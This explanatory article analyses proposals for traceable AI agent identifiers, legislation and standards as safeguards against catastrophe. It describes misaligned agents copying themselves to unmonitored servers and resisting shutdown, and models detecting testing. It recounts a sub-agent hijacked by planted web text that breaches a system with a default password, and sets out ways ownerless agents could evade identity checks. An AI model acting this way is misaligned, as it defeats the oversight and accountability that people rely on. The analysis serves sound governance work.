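# Traceable identity for AI agents as a safeguard against catastrophe

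## What an AI agent identifier is and what it links

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling software tools, sending messages or spending money, with little step-by-step direction from a person. An agent identifier is a value that accompanies those actions and distinguishes the agent from others. It may also link to records about the agent, much as a licence plate links to a vehicle's registration. Some AI safety researchers and legislators want agents to carry identifiers that can be traced to a responsible person or organisation, because they think this would help prevent or contain catastrophic harm.

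The current proposal comes from three papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) listed identifiers as one way for outsiders to learn where, how and by whom agents are used. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) worked out what an identifier should refer to. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treated linking an agent to a legal person as a separate problem.

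### One request and the records it leaves

Suppose that Dana, who sells used farm machinery, asks an AI agent to find out which dealers in her region are short of spare parts. The agent starts two other agents, called sub-agents, to help. One reads public listings. The other finds a dealer's online ordering system, logs in with the software's default password, and requests the complete customer file. The dealer's records would look much the same whether Dana wanted the file, the sub-agent decided on its own to request it, or text that a stranger had planted on a web page diverted the sub-agent from its task.

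This example involves three instances (an instance is one running copy of an agent), and all three may use the same underlying model. Dana is the operator because she deploys the agent and holds the account it runs on. She is also the principal, the legal person on whose behalf it acts. If she had paid a marketing firm to run the agent for her, the firm would be the operator and Dana the principal. The provider is the company that hosts the model and keeps the account records. Chan and his co-authors call the provider the "deployer", which is easy to confuse with the operator. The dealer's ordering system is the outside service.

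The harmful request begins when the sub-agent's software sends the provider a text description of the situation and the model on the provider's servers returns a text instruction to query the ordering system. The provider can therefore see the model's full input and output, and it knows which account to bill. It may no longer have that text a month later, because some providers offer business customers a service without logging. According to *Visibility into AI Agents*, Google's version kept records for 72 hours.

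Next, the agent software, on Dana's laptop or a server she rents, turns the instruction into a network request. If Dana keeps a log, it may show that one agent started two others and which of them made the request. Even then, the log can be incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the log records agent B's call to an outside service, but not that agent A gave B the task.

The request is encrypted, so the internet company can record little beyond which address contacted which, when, and how much data they exchanged. The dealer's system then records the time, the IP address the request came from, the login and the file requested. The login is the factory default, so it doesn't identify anyone. The record doesn't name Dana, the provider or the main agent, and the dealer may be unable to tell that the visitor was an AI agent.

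### From action to agent, from agent to person

An investigator has to trace that sequence backwards, which requires two links. The first connects an action, such as a request, to the agent instance that took it. The second connects the agent to a legal person who is responsible for it. Chan and colleagues call making this second link "identity binding" and divide it into two steps, first checking who the person is and then tying that identity to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and release it only when, say, a court case requires it.

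Either link can exist without the other. Suppose Dana's sub-agent signs every message with the same cryptographic key, but nobody has checked who owns the key. The dealer can prove that one agent raided his system and two others the week before, but he doesn't know whom to contact. If a company instead gives forty agents one shared access key, the key identifies the company but not the agent that acted or the employee who started it. Shared keys are common. *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and products (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), cites industry figures that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, while 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

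In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the tie between an AI's action and some human principal "thin" identity. "Thick" identity means sorting AI entities into persistent units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law could sanction the agent itself. They think thin identity will not be enough, because owners cannot foresee or supervise every decision an agent makes. They may be right, but an identifier of the kind proposed here provides only thin identity. A number can distinguish Dana's two sub-agents without showing whether they had the same goal.

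### Identifier, credential, registry entry and log

People use "ID" for several things with different functions. In *IDs for AI Systems*, an identifier is a unique string that refers to an instance. The paper's simplest design has two parts, one shared by all instances of a product and one specific to a single instance. The string alone doesn't prove which agent is using it, since anyone can enter another agent's identifier. The paper compares it with the digital object identifiers on academic articles, which are unique and persistent but give no reliable way to check whether a given file is the article its identifier refers to.

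An agent proves its identity with a credential, typically a token or certificate signed by an issuer. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish bearer tokens, which work for anyone who captures them, from tokens that require a fresh signature with a private key at each use, which are useless to a thief who has only the token. Both kinds establish who is connecting but not what that party will do next, since planted instructions can hijack an agent moments after it has properly authenticated.

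A registry entry links the identifier to other facts, most importantly an owner of record. It matters who writes the entry. Under A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes a "card" with its name, skills and contact point, but the operator fills in the card and no third party verifies it.

Finally, the log records events. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example log entry for a call between agents, with fields for the calling agent, the agent called, the parent task, the permissions used, the time and the outcome. If nobody verified the identifiers in a log, it shows only who the callers claimed to be.

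If the dealer's system had required identification, the sub-agent would have had to send a number and a signature proving that the number was its own. The system would have stored the number and the signature with the request, and an authorized person could have looked up the number.

### What addresses and logins already do

Investigators can often use an internet provider's records to match an IP address to a subscriber. But addresses are reassigned, and many users can share one. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) also points out that several agents may run on one device, while a single agent may use several devices and connections. An IP address therefore identifies a point on the network, and sometimes a household, but does not reliably identify an agent instance.

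Login tokens, the strings a service issues after a login so that software can act under the user's account, come closer. If the service has checked its customers' identities, as banks must, a token can be traced to a named person. But each token belongs to one service, so it cannot connect what an agent did at the dealer's with what it did at a bank. It also cannot connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. If the dealer cancels a token, the agent can keep operating on other services.

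OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, also fits agents poorly because it assumes that a person consents on the spot and passes access once, to one program. When developers apply it to agents unchanged, Otsuka and colleagues write, the agent may replay the user's own token, and the service cannot tell Dana from her software. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, requires the record to distinguish the user from the agent. Newer "on-behalf-of" tokens do this by listing the two separately.

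Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user's agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps with different providers, and has each make scam telephone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID, which contains a link to the original agent, and the police follow the links to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could instead ask internet companies to trace the IP addresses, and that IDs might save time without making anything newly possible. Similarly, a patient investigator with the right warrants might well trace Dana from the dealer's log to her home without an ID, at least if she worked there and hid nothing.

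### Copies, branches and sub-agents

AI agents lack the lasting physical form that helps identify people and aircraft. A person's body stays the same through sleep, travel and changes of job, and an aircraft keeps one airframe, with its maintenance and incident history recorded under its tail number. Anyone who holds an agent's model file, software image or access key can duplicate it, and no cryptographic test can tell the copies apart. Behaviour doesn't identify an agent either, because the same prompt can produce different actions. Many agents exist only for the length of one tool call. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) observes that there is no physical thing to find and no legal entity to hold liable.

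Arbel and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an invented case. A home assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, and the copies bring in models from other companies. Three months later, federal agents call about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. The small sub-agents that probed the routers no longer exist, and nobody claims the build number of the agent that approved one of the routes. Deliberate concealment would make tracing even harder. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity.

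So what should the identifier refer to? If it named the model, everyone who used that model would share it. If it named the server process, it would show that a trusted process was running but not which user's instructions were steering it. *IDs for AI Systems* settles on the instance, which it defines by a user and a history of interaction, and which for most purposes is about the same as one chat session. Two instances of one product can behave quite differently because of their instructions, a malfunction or a hijacking, so a past incident tells an investigator most about the instance in which it happened. This choice then calls for rules about copying, which the paper offers tentatively:

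| What happens | What the provider should do |
|---|---|
| A user opens a new session | Issue a new identifier |
| A user reloads a saved session | Keep the old identifier, since earlier incidents still matter |
| A session splits into two branches | Give each branch its own identifier, with a link to the ancestor |
| Several instances combine into one | Issue a new identifier, with links to the components |
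| A user fine-tunes (further trains) the model | Change the part that names the system, with a link to the original |
| An instance starts a sub-agent | Link the sub-agent's identifier to its parent's |

The authors acknowledge that users can get around these rules. A user can paste an old conversation into a fresh session, or run a program that blends the outputs of two hosted instances, and the provider then sees two ordinary sessions and no third agent. To detect the pasting, a provider would have to compare the contents of a customer's sessions, which the authors would reserve for high-stakes uses. *Agentic Communication Networks* raises a more basic doubt, that the added complexity and privacy problems of giving identities to short-lived instances may outweigh the benefits.

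Sub-agents are the hardest part of this. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent can currently create others with no registration and no record of the legal authority under which each acts. Several designs would fix this with a chain of signatures. In *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), the sub-agent presents its own key together with signatures that run back through each parent to a key issued to the first agent. The service counts the signatures to learn how many steps separate the sub-agent from the first agent. In *InterSAGE* (2026), the parent requests a credential for its child from a central component, which checks that the child's powers are a subset of the parent's ($S_{\text{child}} \subseteq S_{\text{parent}}$) and that the chain has not grown too long. Revoking the parent's credential also invalidates those of all its descendants. With either design, the dealer could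 have kept a chain linking the second sub-agent to Dana's main agent, and the chain would have remained after the sub-agent was gone. Linking the main agent to Dana would still require an owner binding.

None of this is routine yet. Otsuka and colleagues, writing in April 2026, found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of several agents verify the chain back to the person who started it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also warns that full records of one workflow with dozens of calls, several sub-agents and thousands of documents produce a graph too large to query quickly. It suggests keeping complete records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) stresses that authorising an agent is separate from how the agent later behaves, so even a perfect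 chain leaves some questions open. The chain would show that Dana's agent started the sub-agent, but not that anyone told the sub-agent to take the customer file.

### The original proposals and their limits

*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and his co-authors, proposes using the identifier alongside real-time monitoring, in which a provider or service flags bad behaviour as it happens and need not store anything, and activity logs, which investigators can use afterwards. It leaves open which outputs should carry the identifier, who may see it, and how specific it should be. It also suggests attaching an "agent card" with facts about the underlying system, the particular instance, and the people and firms behind it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds certificates, with which a third party could vouch for an agent's properties.

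The gap these papers discuss most often is the agent without a provider. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to copy, on private hardware, or assemble an agent from parts that different companies host. *IDs for AI Systems* leaves the practical details of this case to later work. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that cloud companies and outside services could turn away agents without identifiers, but acknowledges that an agent might avoid the check by using a service's ordinary website and behaving like a human visitor.

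Because an ID could be forged, the dealer can trust it only if it arrives unaltered, comes from the issuer it names and belongs to the instance that presents it, and if the dealer has reason to trust that issuer. The paper suggests that existing cryptography can handle the first three conditions, and it sets the fourth aside. It also anticipates failures. An attacker who uses somebody else's ID could cause an innocent user to be accused without the means to contest it, so the paper advises against treating an ID as sole or conclusive evidence.

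Agent identifiers also create privacy risks. If agents do much of what people now do for themselves, records about agents will reveal a lot about people. A database that ties identifiers to accounts can leak, and a government can demand it. Identifiers may help attackers pick out valuable targets, and less anonymity could deter whistleblowers. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that because a handful of companies supply most cloud computing, oversight through them could come close to monitoring much of society.

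These large reservations come from the papers that proposed the scheme, and their recommendations reflect them. *Visibility into AI Agents* asks for further study before anyone adopts its measures. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experiments in settings such as financial transactions and contact with real people, and would still admit agents without IDs, perhaps at a slower rate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, and doubts that anyone could bind an identity to actions as small as a mouse click. It also leaves open who may ask an intermediary for the name behind an agent, and on what conditions.

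## The catastrophic-risk argument, premise by premise

Agent identifiers might be worth having for everyday reasons, such as tracing scam calls, but the claim that they would help prevent a catastrophe is stronger and needs its own support. A catastrophe here means harm so large or so hard to reverse that no later punishment or compensation could make up for it. Examples include an engineered pandemic, a lasting failure of a country's power and hospital networks, and AI systems that people can no longer shut down. Identifiers are harder to justify on these grounds because their most obvious use is finding who was responsible after the harm has happened.

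### Three routes to a catastrophe

In misuse, a person intends the harm and an agent does some of the work. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that AI models have outperformed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biochemical misuse and that users can consistently get around the models' safeguards.

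A misaligned agent pursues goals that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The fear is that such an agent could copy itself to unmonitored servers, earn money there and resist shutdown. Bengio and colleagues regard some behaviour that developers already see in testing as an early warning of this, including models' ability to detect when they are being tested.

An accident can spread without a criminal or a hidden goal. Someone misconfigures a system or an agent misreads an instruction, and the error repeats across thousands of instances that share the same model and flaw. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a small real case in which the error did not spread. While the developer Anthropic was evaluating AI systems, a configuration error gave them internet access, and they reached other organisations' systems.

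Investigators are looking for a different kind of person in each route. Someone who misuses an agent will hide. An operator whose agent made a mistake usually has less reason to hide, and may not know about the mistake until someone contacts them. A misaligned agent may have an operator who is as surprised as the victim, or no operator.

### Finding a responsible party

Advocates seldom set out their case premise by premise. Doing so produces three arguments with different weak points. In the lists below, "empirical" marks a premise that evidence could confirm or refute, and "adoption" marks one that holds only if many agents or services take part.

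The argument from tracing runs as follows:

1. Agents will take part in attempts at catastrophic harm, or in smaller incidents that lead up to one, and somebody will notice. (Empirical)
2. The agent involved will have carried an identifier, and a service will have recorded it. (Adoption)
3. The identifier will lead to a real legal person, and not to a false name, a shell company or a stolen account. (Empirical)
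4. Investigators could not have found that person as quickly from IP addresses, payments and provider records. (Empirical)
5. Finding the person will stop the harm, limit it or make later harm less likely. (Empirical)

Tracing would be useful even if only the customers of large providers carried identifiers, because investigators could trace those customers. The main doubts are whether identifiers add anything to existing records and whether finding who is behind an agent helps. Chan and colleagues conceded that police could often work from IP addresses instead. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) acknowledge that the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were eventually traced to OpenAI, but argue that future attacks could be harder to attribute.

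Identifying who was responsible does little good once a pandemic has begun. To reduce catastrophic risk, tracing has to deter people who expect to be caught, expose the cause of a small incident before a large one happens, or help someone reach an operator who can switch the agent off while the damage is still growing.

### Exposing agents that have no responsible party

The second argument concerns ownerless agents, those for which no person or organisation currently exercises or accepts responsibility:

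1. Some agents will run without an owner, and they will be more dangerous than most. (Empirical, and so far largely a forecast)
2. Nearly all legitimate agents will carry an identifier with an owner binding. (Adoption)
3. Services will be able to recognise an agent that presents no identifier, even if it poses as a person. (Empirical)
4. An ownerless agent will find it hard to steal, buy or borrow a valid identifier. (Empirical)
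5. Services or authorities will act on a missing identifier in time. (Adoption, this time by services)

This argument requires far wider adoption than tracing does. Imagine a hypothetical population of a million agents, 100 of which are ownerless. If half of the others are registered, about 500,000 legitimate agents lack an identifier, and about 1 in 5,000 agents without one is ownerless. If 99.9% of the others are registered, only about 1,000 legitimate agents lack an identifier, and the proportion rises to about 1 in 11. A missing identifier is therefore no reason to investigate when half are registered, but it may be when 99.9% are.

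### Showing governments what agents are doing

The third argument is about visibility:

1. Governments lack information about agents that would help them prevent catastrophes. (Empirical)
2. Identifiers, combined with logs, would cover the activity that matters. (Adoption)
3. Governments would have lawful access to the records and could pick out dangerous patterns in them. (Empirical, and partly a question of law)
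4. Statistics that identify nobody would not serve as well. (Empirical)
5. Governments would act on what they learned. (Empirical)

The volume of records alone makes the third premise hard to satisfy. Hadfield and colleagues cite a report by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by more than 1,700%. The fourth premise is also open to doubt, since Hadfield and colleagues themselves propose that AI companies publish regular statistics on how their deployed models behave. Governments would learn a good deal from these statistics without any operator being named.

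### Who makes the case, and how far they take it

Hadfield and colleagues give the fullest recent version of the argument. Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University, and Dan Hendrycks and Leo Wu work at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. They wrote after an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. They argue for both tracing agents and detecting ownerless ones, because a malicious operator might cover its tracks and an AI with no human principal might run itself on poorly monitored infrastructure.

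They would ask more of agents as the stakes rise, for higher-risk activities such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. These examples are well chosen, since a person planning a catastrophe might have to go through a business for each of them. But under the workshop's design, in which a registry holds the name behind a pseudonym, verification is optional and any service may ignore identity altogether. They present this as an advantage, and add that the scheme could start without new legislation. It is an advantage for tracing, where every additional identifier helps, but a serious weakness for detecting ownerless agents, because a service that doesn't check for identifiers won't notice when one is missing.

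The Singapore Consensus includes "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Each agent would have a unique, verifiable identifier, along with credentials that expire, that grant only specified powers and that the agent cannot pass on. Bengio and colleagues list three functions for these: letting other parties verify whom they are dealing with, attributing actions to "the relevant agent or deployment" afterwards, and supporting intervention when a system malfunctions or causes harm. Such attribution need not identify a person by name, and none of the functions concerns ownerless agents or government visibility. The contributors also include Hendrycks and Alan Chan, so this endorsement is not independent of the earlier proposals.

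An episode in June 2026 suggests why intervention might depend on identity. According to Biometric Update, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Better identification would have allowed a narrower response, although the missing information was about customers rather than agents.

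Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, raised concerns about access control inside government at a defence intelligence conference in August 2026. Agencies have no common identity system for deciding what an agent may read or change, and his office planned to begin pilots in the autumn. His name became attached to "birth certificates" for agents, but the phrase "digital birth certificate" comes from the summary in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), which doesn't attribute it to him as a quotation. His remarks support identifiers as ordinary security practice and have little bearing on catastrophe.

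### What the bills would require

The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency, to write standards and guidance for organisations, according to the sponsors' summary, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). These would cover how to keep an inventory of agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time, and cut off their access. That is considerably less than Representative Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat behind the bill, claimed when he said it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", as quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*.

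Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that NIST would have a year to produce the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations, though federal contractors bidding for new work would face pressure to meet them. The sponsors' summary is firmer, saying the bill would require contractors and agencies to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. In either version, the bill would help a hospital find the agents on its own network but would not oblige a stranger's agent to identify itself.

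Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closer to registration, though its stated purpose is to promote competition and make it easier for consumers to switch between online services. The June 2026 discussion draft (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) would require platforms with more than 50 million US customers to let users delegate their accounts to an outside agent. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The draft's definition of "provider" includes a person who runs an agent for their own use, so it covers some people whom a rule aimed only at companies would miss.

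Several details limit what the draft bill could do against catastrophic harm. The FTC may allow registration by self-attestation, and it or a certifying body then has up to 180 days to evaluate the entry. The bill allows platforms to turn away an agent whose provider has not registered, but doesn't require them to. The real-time records an agent must keep of its actions are for the user to see, and the user can order their deletion. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address an agent that controls a user's browser and deals with a platform as if it were the user.

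The closest thing to a general mandate targets data scraping. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) defines a "bot" as software that accesses a website or other internet source, and lists AI agents as an example. Ripon Advance's *Lee's bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* describes transparency requirements that the FTC would enforce with civil penalties. Knowing that a visitor is a bot is useful to a website, but it doesn't identify who is responsible for the bot.

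| Measure | Who would have to act | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act, for most organisations | Nobody | Voluntary standards | Announced in September; not law |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, for the federal government | Agencies and contractors | Conditions on buying and deploying agents | As above |
| AI AGENT Act | Providers that want access to large platforms | Registration as a condition of access | Introduced in July; not law |
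| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Operators of bots, including AI agents | Transparency rules with civil penalties | Text dated July; not law |
| NIST, ITU and IETF work | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | Voluntary standards | In progress, with some parts in use |

The first bill's sponsors announced its introduction on 9 September, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it among bills not yet formally introduced. Warner introduced his bill on 21 July without a co-sponsor, and the U.S. Senate's record shows that it was referred to the Commerce Committee. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress sits in January 2027 will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that it is still unclear what form their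 AI legislation will take.

Two bills that deal more directly with catastrophe instead regulate the developers of advanced models, whom the government can already find. WLRN reports that the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it covers only systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing.

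China has gone further towards a central register. Bengio and colleagues describe a 2026 implementation guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, which calls for a platform where anyone could look up an agent's developer, deployment method, interface protocols, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. These details cover the agent and its developer but don't identify the person running a particular instance, whom an investigator would most want to find.

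### Standards at NIST, the ITU and the IETF

Technical work is moving faster than legislation. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, and the affiliated National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has asked industry how existing identity and authorisation standards could apply to agents. In July, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, set up a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents, backed by 54 governments. Biometric Update reports that the ITU's security standards study group went from eight work items on agents to 25 in a year, including work on monitoring agents' behaviour and suspending them.

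The most concrete piece of traceable identity in use is RFC 9421, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols. It lets software attach a cryptographic signature to a web request. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way, Bengio and colleagues report, and Cloudflare uses parts of the same standard to verify agents for the websites it serves. A website's operator can check the signature to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT's agent, but has to ask OpenAI which customer was behind it.

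None of these bodies can decide who must comply, who inspects or what the penalty is. Biometric Update makes this point about standards generally and says those decisions belong to governments. Every premise marked "adoption" above therefore still depends on a law, a large buyer or commercial pressure.

### Why would anyone dangerous register?

The obvious objection is that people planning a catastrophe will not apply for an identifier, and neither will an AI that has escaped its operator. A group preparing a biological attack can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so an attacker who stays outside the system gives up at most about a year of progress. An attacker who wants an identifier can register a front company or steal a credential. The scheme would then collect records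 about millions of harmless users and miss the few people it was meant to catch.

Advocates can reply that the scheme can work even if dangerous agents don't register. If legitimate agents do, services can refuse unregistered ones without losing much legitimate business. An attacker's agent may run on private hardware, but it still needs things that other people control, such as money, computing power and laboratory supplies. Banks similarly refuse to open accounts for people who won't identify themselves. This makes money laundering slower and riskier, even though banks don't expect launderers to give their real names.

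This reply has merit, but refusal works only on an agent that requests access. Dana's sub-agent, in the earlier example, used a factory password on a system that didn't check who was connecting, and the agents that reached Hugging Face exploited vulnerabilities. This limitation matters because cyberattacks are among the most likely routes to catastrophe through misuse.

An agent can also pose as a person. To prevent this, a service has to make its human customers prove that they are human, and Hadfield and colleagues list that friction as one of the drawbacks of identity systems. They also say that a rogue AI shut out of ordinary finance may turn to cryptocurrency, which has no identity layer. They suggest that AI companies train agents to avoid unregulated currencies unless a person authorises their use, but this would not stop an agent whose operator had removed the training.

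The objection is also too broad. It applies to people who hide and to agents that have escaped, but hardly to accidents, where the operator is usually a legitimate business with no reason to avoid registering. It doesn't cover all misalignment either, since an agent can go wrong while running under a valid identifier.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Researchers could test the reply directly by having agents without a valid identifier attempt harmless versions of the steps that matter, such as opening an account, renting chips or placing a DNA order that ought to raise an alarm. They could then measure how often services refuse, and how much time and money an agent needs to get past a refusal by posing as a person or buying a credential. The objection holds if this takes an afternoon and fifty dollars, but the refusals would be a real obstacle if it takes weeks of work or the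 help of a human accomplice.

When a group of banks or cloud companies starts refusing unregistered agents, attacks may fall overall or move to competitors that still admit such agents. Counting attacks only at the companies that refuse would make the policy look successful in both cases, so an evaluation also has to count attacks at their competitors.

Incident reports could settle much of the rest if they recorded whether the agent ran on a provider's account or on private hardware, and whether it accessed a service in the ordinary way or broke in. The evidence from the 2026 incidents is mixed. According to Biometric Update, the ones it describes all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers, so the agents belonged to well-known developers that would presumably have registered. But allowing websites to turn away unregistered visitors would not have closed the vulnerabilities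 at Hugging Face.

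## Levels of identity resolution

Tracing an incident, noticing an ownerless agent and informing a government each require a different amount of information about who is behind an agent. Identity resolution is how narrowly the available information picks out that party, from "some agent" to a named person. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, argues that what a service needs to know about an agent that contacts it depends on the problem the service is trying to solve. The service might want to settle who pays when an agent overspends, offer agents a more efficient way to order, block malicious requests, or protect a business that relies on people seeing its advertisements. Some of these purposes may not require identifying the agent.

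### Six levels, from a count to a name

Suppose that Dana's sub-agent, which took a customer file from a dealer's ordering system, had complied with each of six schemes. What the dealer and others could learn would have differed as follows, starting with the lowest resolution:

| Level | What the dealer learns during the request | What others can learn, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate counts | Nothing about this visitor | A government or the public learns, at the end of a month or quarter, how many agents did this kind of thing |
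| Agent label | The visitor is an AI agent | Anyone with the dealer's log can later separate agents from people |
| Model or provider | Which model the agent uses, or which company hosts it | The provider can search its accounts for the customer if the dealer or the police ask |
| Persistent pseudonym | This is the same agent that visited last week | Services that compare their logs can work out where else the agent went |
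| Openable pseudonym | The same, plus an assurance that a legal person is behind the agent | A court or other authorised body can obtain Dana's name afterwards |
| Visible name | Dana's name | Every other service the agent visits learns her name at once |

The signed requests of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent identify it at the provider level. NIST is starting lower, and wants baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated a task to them, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

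The levels are only roughly ordered. An agent can keep one pseudonym for years without revealing its provider, for example if its operator generated the key on a private machine. An openable pseudonym and a visible name identify the same person but differ in who learns the name and when. Aggregate counts hide names from readers, but the provider that compiled the counts may know every customer.

### Measuring what is missing

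If $N$ operators are equally likely to be behind an action, $\log_2 N$ bits of information are missing. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the list of candidates. An investigator who knows only that some living person is responsible has about 8.2 billion candidates:

$$\log_2(8.2 \times 10^9) \approx 33 \text{ bits}$$

If the investigator then learns that one of 1,024 operators is responsible, the evidence has supplied 23 of the 33 bits. Ten are still missing, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one.

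By the same arithmetic, the steps between levels are very unequal. If a quarter of the world's people ran agents, learning that a visitor was an agent would supply only 2 bits. Learning that its provider was a company with a million customers would supply 13 bits and leave 20. A new pseudonym supplies no information about the operator on the day it first appears, except to whoever is allowed to open it, who can get all the missing bits.

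Candidates are seldom equally likely. If operator $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being responsible, the average amount missing is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If one of 1,024 candidates has a 50% chance of being responsible and the rest share the other 50% equally, about 6 bits of identifying information are missing, compared with 10 when all are equally likely.

The number of bits needed to identify someone doesn't measure how much work it takes to get them. A provider with good billing records can supply 20 bits with one search, but if two business partners share a login, there may be no record that supplies the one bit needed to tell them apart. A trace can also supply every bit and still lead to someone other than the person responsible. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese national identity system for agents that they and their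 institutions built. They expect a black market in verified accounts, as other real-name systems have produced. Their system checks a person's identity only once, so one person could be paid to lend their name to any number of agents. A trace would correctly identify that person, but investigators would still have to find whoever was paying them.

### Linkability, verification and access

Resolution differs from linkability, the ability to tell that two actions came from the same agent or operator. A hotel that takes a guest's name for one booking has high resolution but learns nothing about the guest's other dealings. A pseudonym that an agent uses everywhere links its actions without identifying its owner. In the Chinese system, an agent's identifier is public and the same at every service, so services that pool their records can assemble a history of the agent even though none of them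 can look up its owner.

That history may reveal who the owner is. He and colleagues mention an agent that books one household's appointments, and concede that no identity system can prevent such exposure. If an agent's bookings show that its operator lives in a town of 8,000 people, they provide about 20 of the 33 bits needed to single out one person in the world. The bookings may also reveal more than a name would. Flanagan imagines instructions to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the traveller to a job interview without the current employer finding out. An ordinary browsing record might show only visits to some airline websites.

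Strength of verification is how good the evidence for a claim is, whatever the claim's resolution. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, a draft submitted to the IETF, distinguishes three sources of assurance: the company running the agent can vouch for it, secure hardware can supply evidence about the environment it runs in, or an independent party can vouch for it. If only the company vouches for the agent, nobody else has confirmed which model the agent uses. A well-verified provider may therefore be more useful to an investigator than an unverified name typed into a form.

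Systems also verify some facts better than others. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports an assessment of government systems by Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank. She rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partly able to establish on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. There is not yet a way to confirm that an agent has authority for a specific action.

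Who can see an owner's identity is a separate choice. Services in the Chinese system can check that an agent has a verified owner, but only a legal authority can obtain the name, by compelling two government agencies in turn. A business that an agent has defrauded therefore can't find out whom to sue without first starting a legal process, which He and colleagues defend as necessary to keep names from everyone else. Two schemes with identical records can have very different effects on privacy, depending on who can read the records and whether anyone checks their reasons for doing so.

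### Software identity and instance identity

OAuth, the login standard, gives a piece of software one identifier when its developer registers it. Flanagan reports that a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco discussed how the identity of the software differs from the identity of one running instance of it, a distinction that OAuth's users have often blurred.

McGuinness, in *client instances are actors not new clients*, uses an invented breach to illustrate why it matters to identify the individual copy of an agent. An employee called Alice has approved the use of planner-agent, and its vendor runs thousands of copies. At 14:32 one copy reads customer records, with valid permission, and sends 80,000 of them to an outside address. The log contains Alice's account, the product's name and the permission she gave. It doesn't show which copy made the request, whether another agent had started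 that copy, or whether the vendor's other customers are affected. Without that information, the vendor may have to shut the product down for everyone.

Investigators can know the user's name and still be unable to find the agent. If the vendor had 4,096 copies running, they would need another 12 bits of information to identify the right copy. Any claim about resolution therefore has to specify whether it concerns the person, the software or the running copy.

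McGuinness would put an identifier for the running copy in the token the agent presents. Registering every copy as separate software would be impractical, since 1,000 agents that each started five sub-agents a day would generate about 1.8 million registrations a year. With this identifier, the vendor could cut off one copy and leave the others running, although tokens already issued might keep working until they expired.

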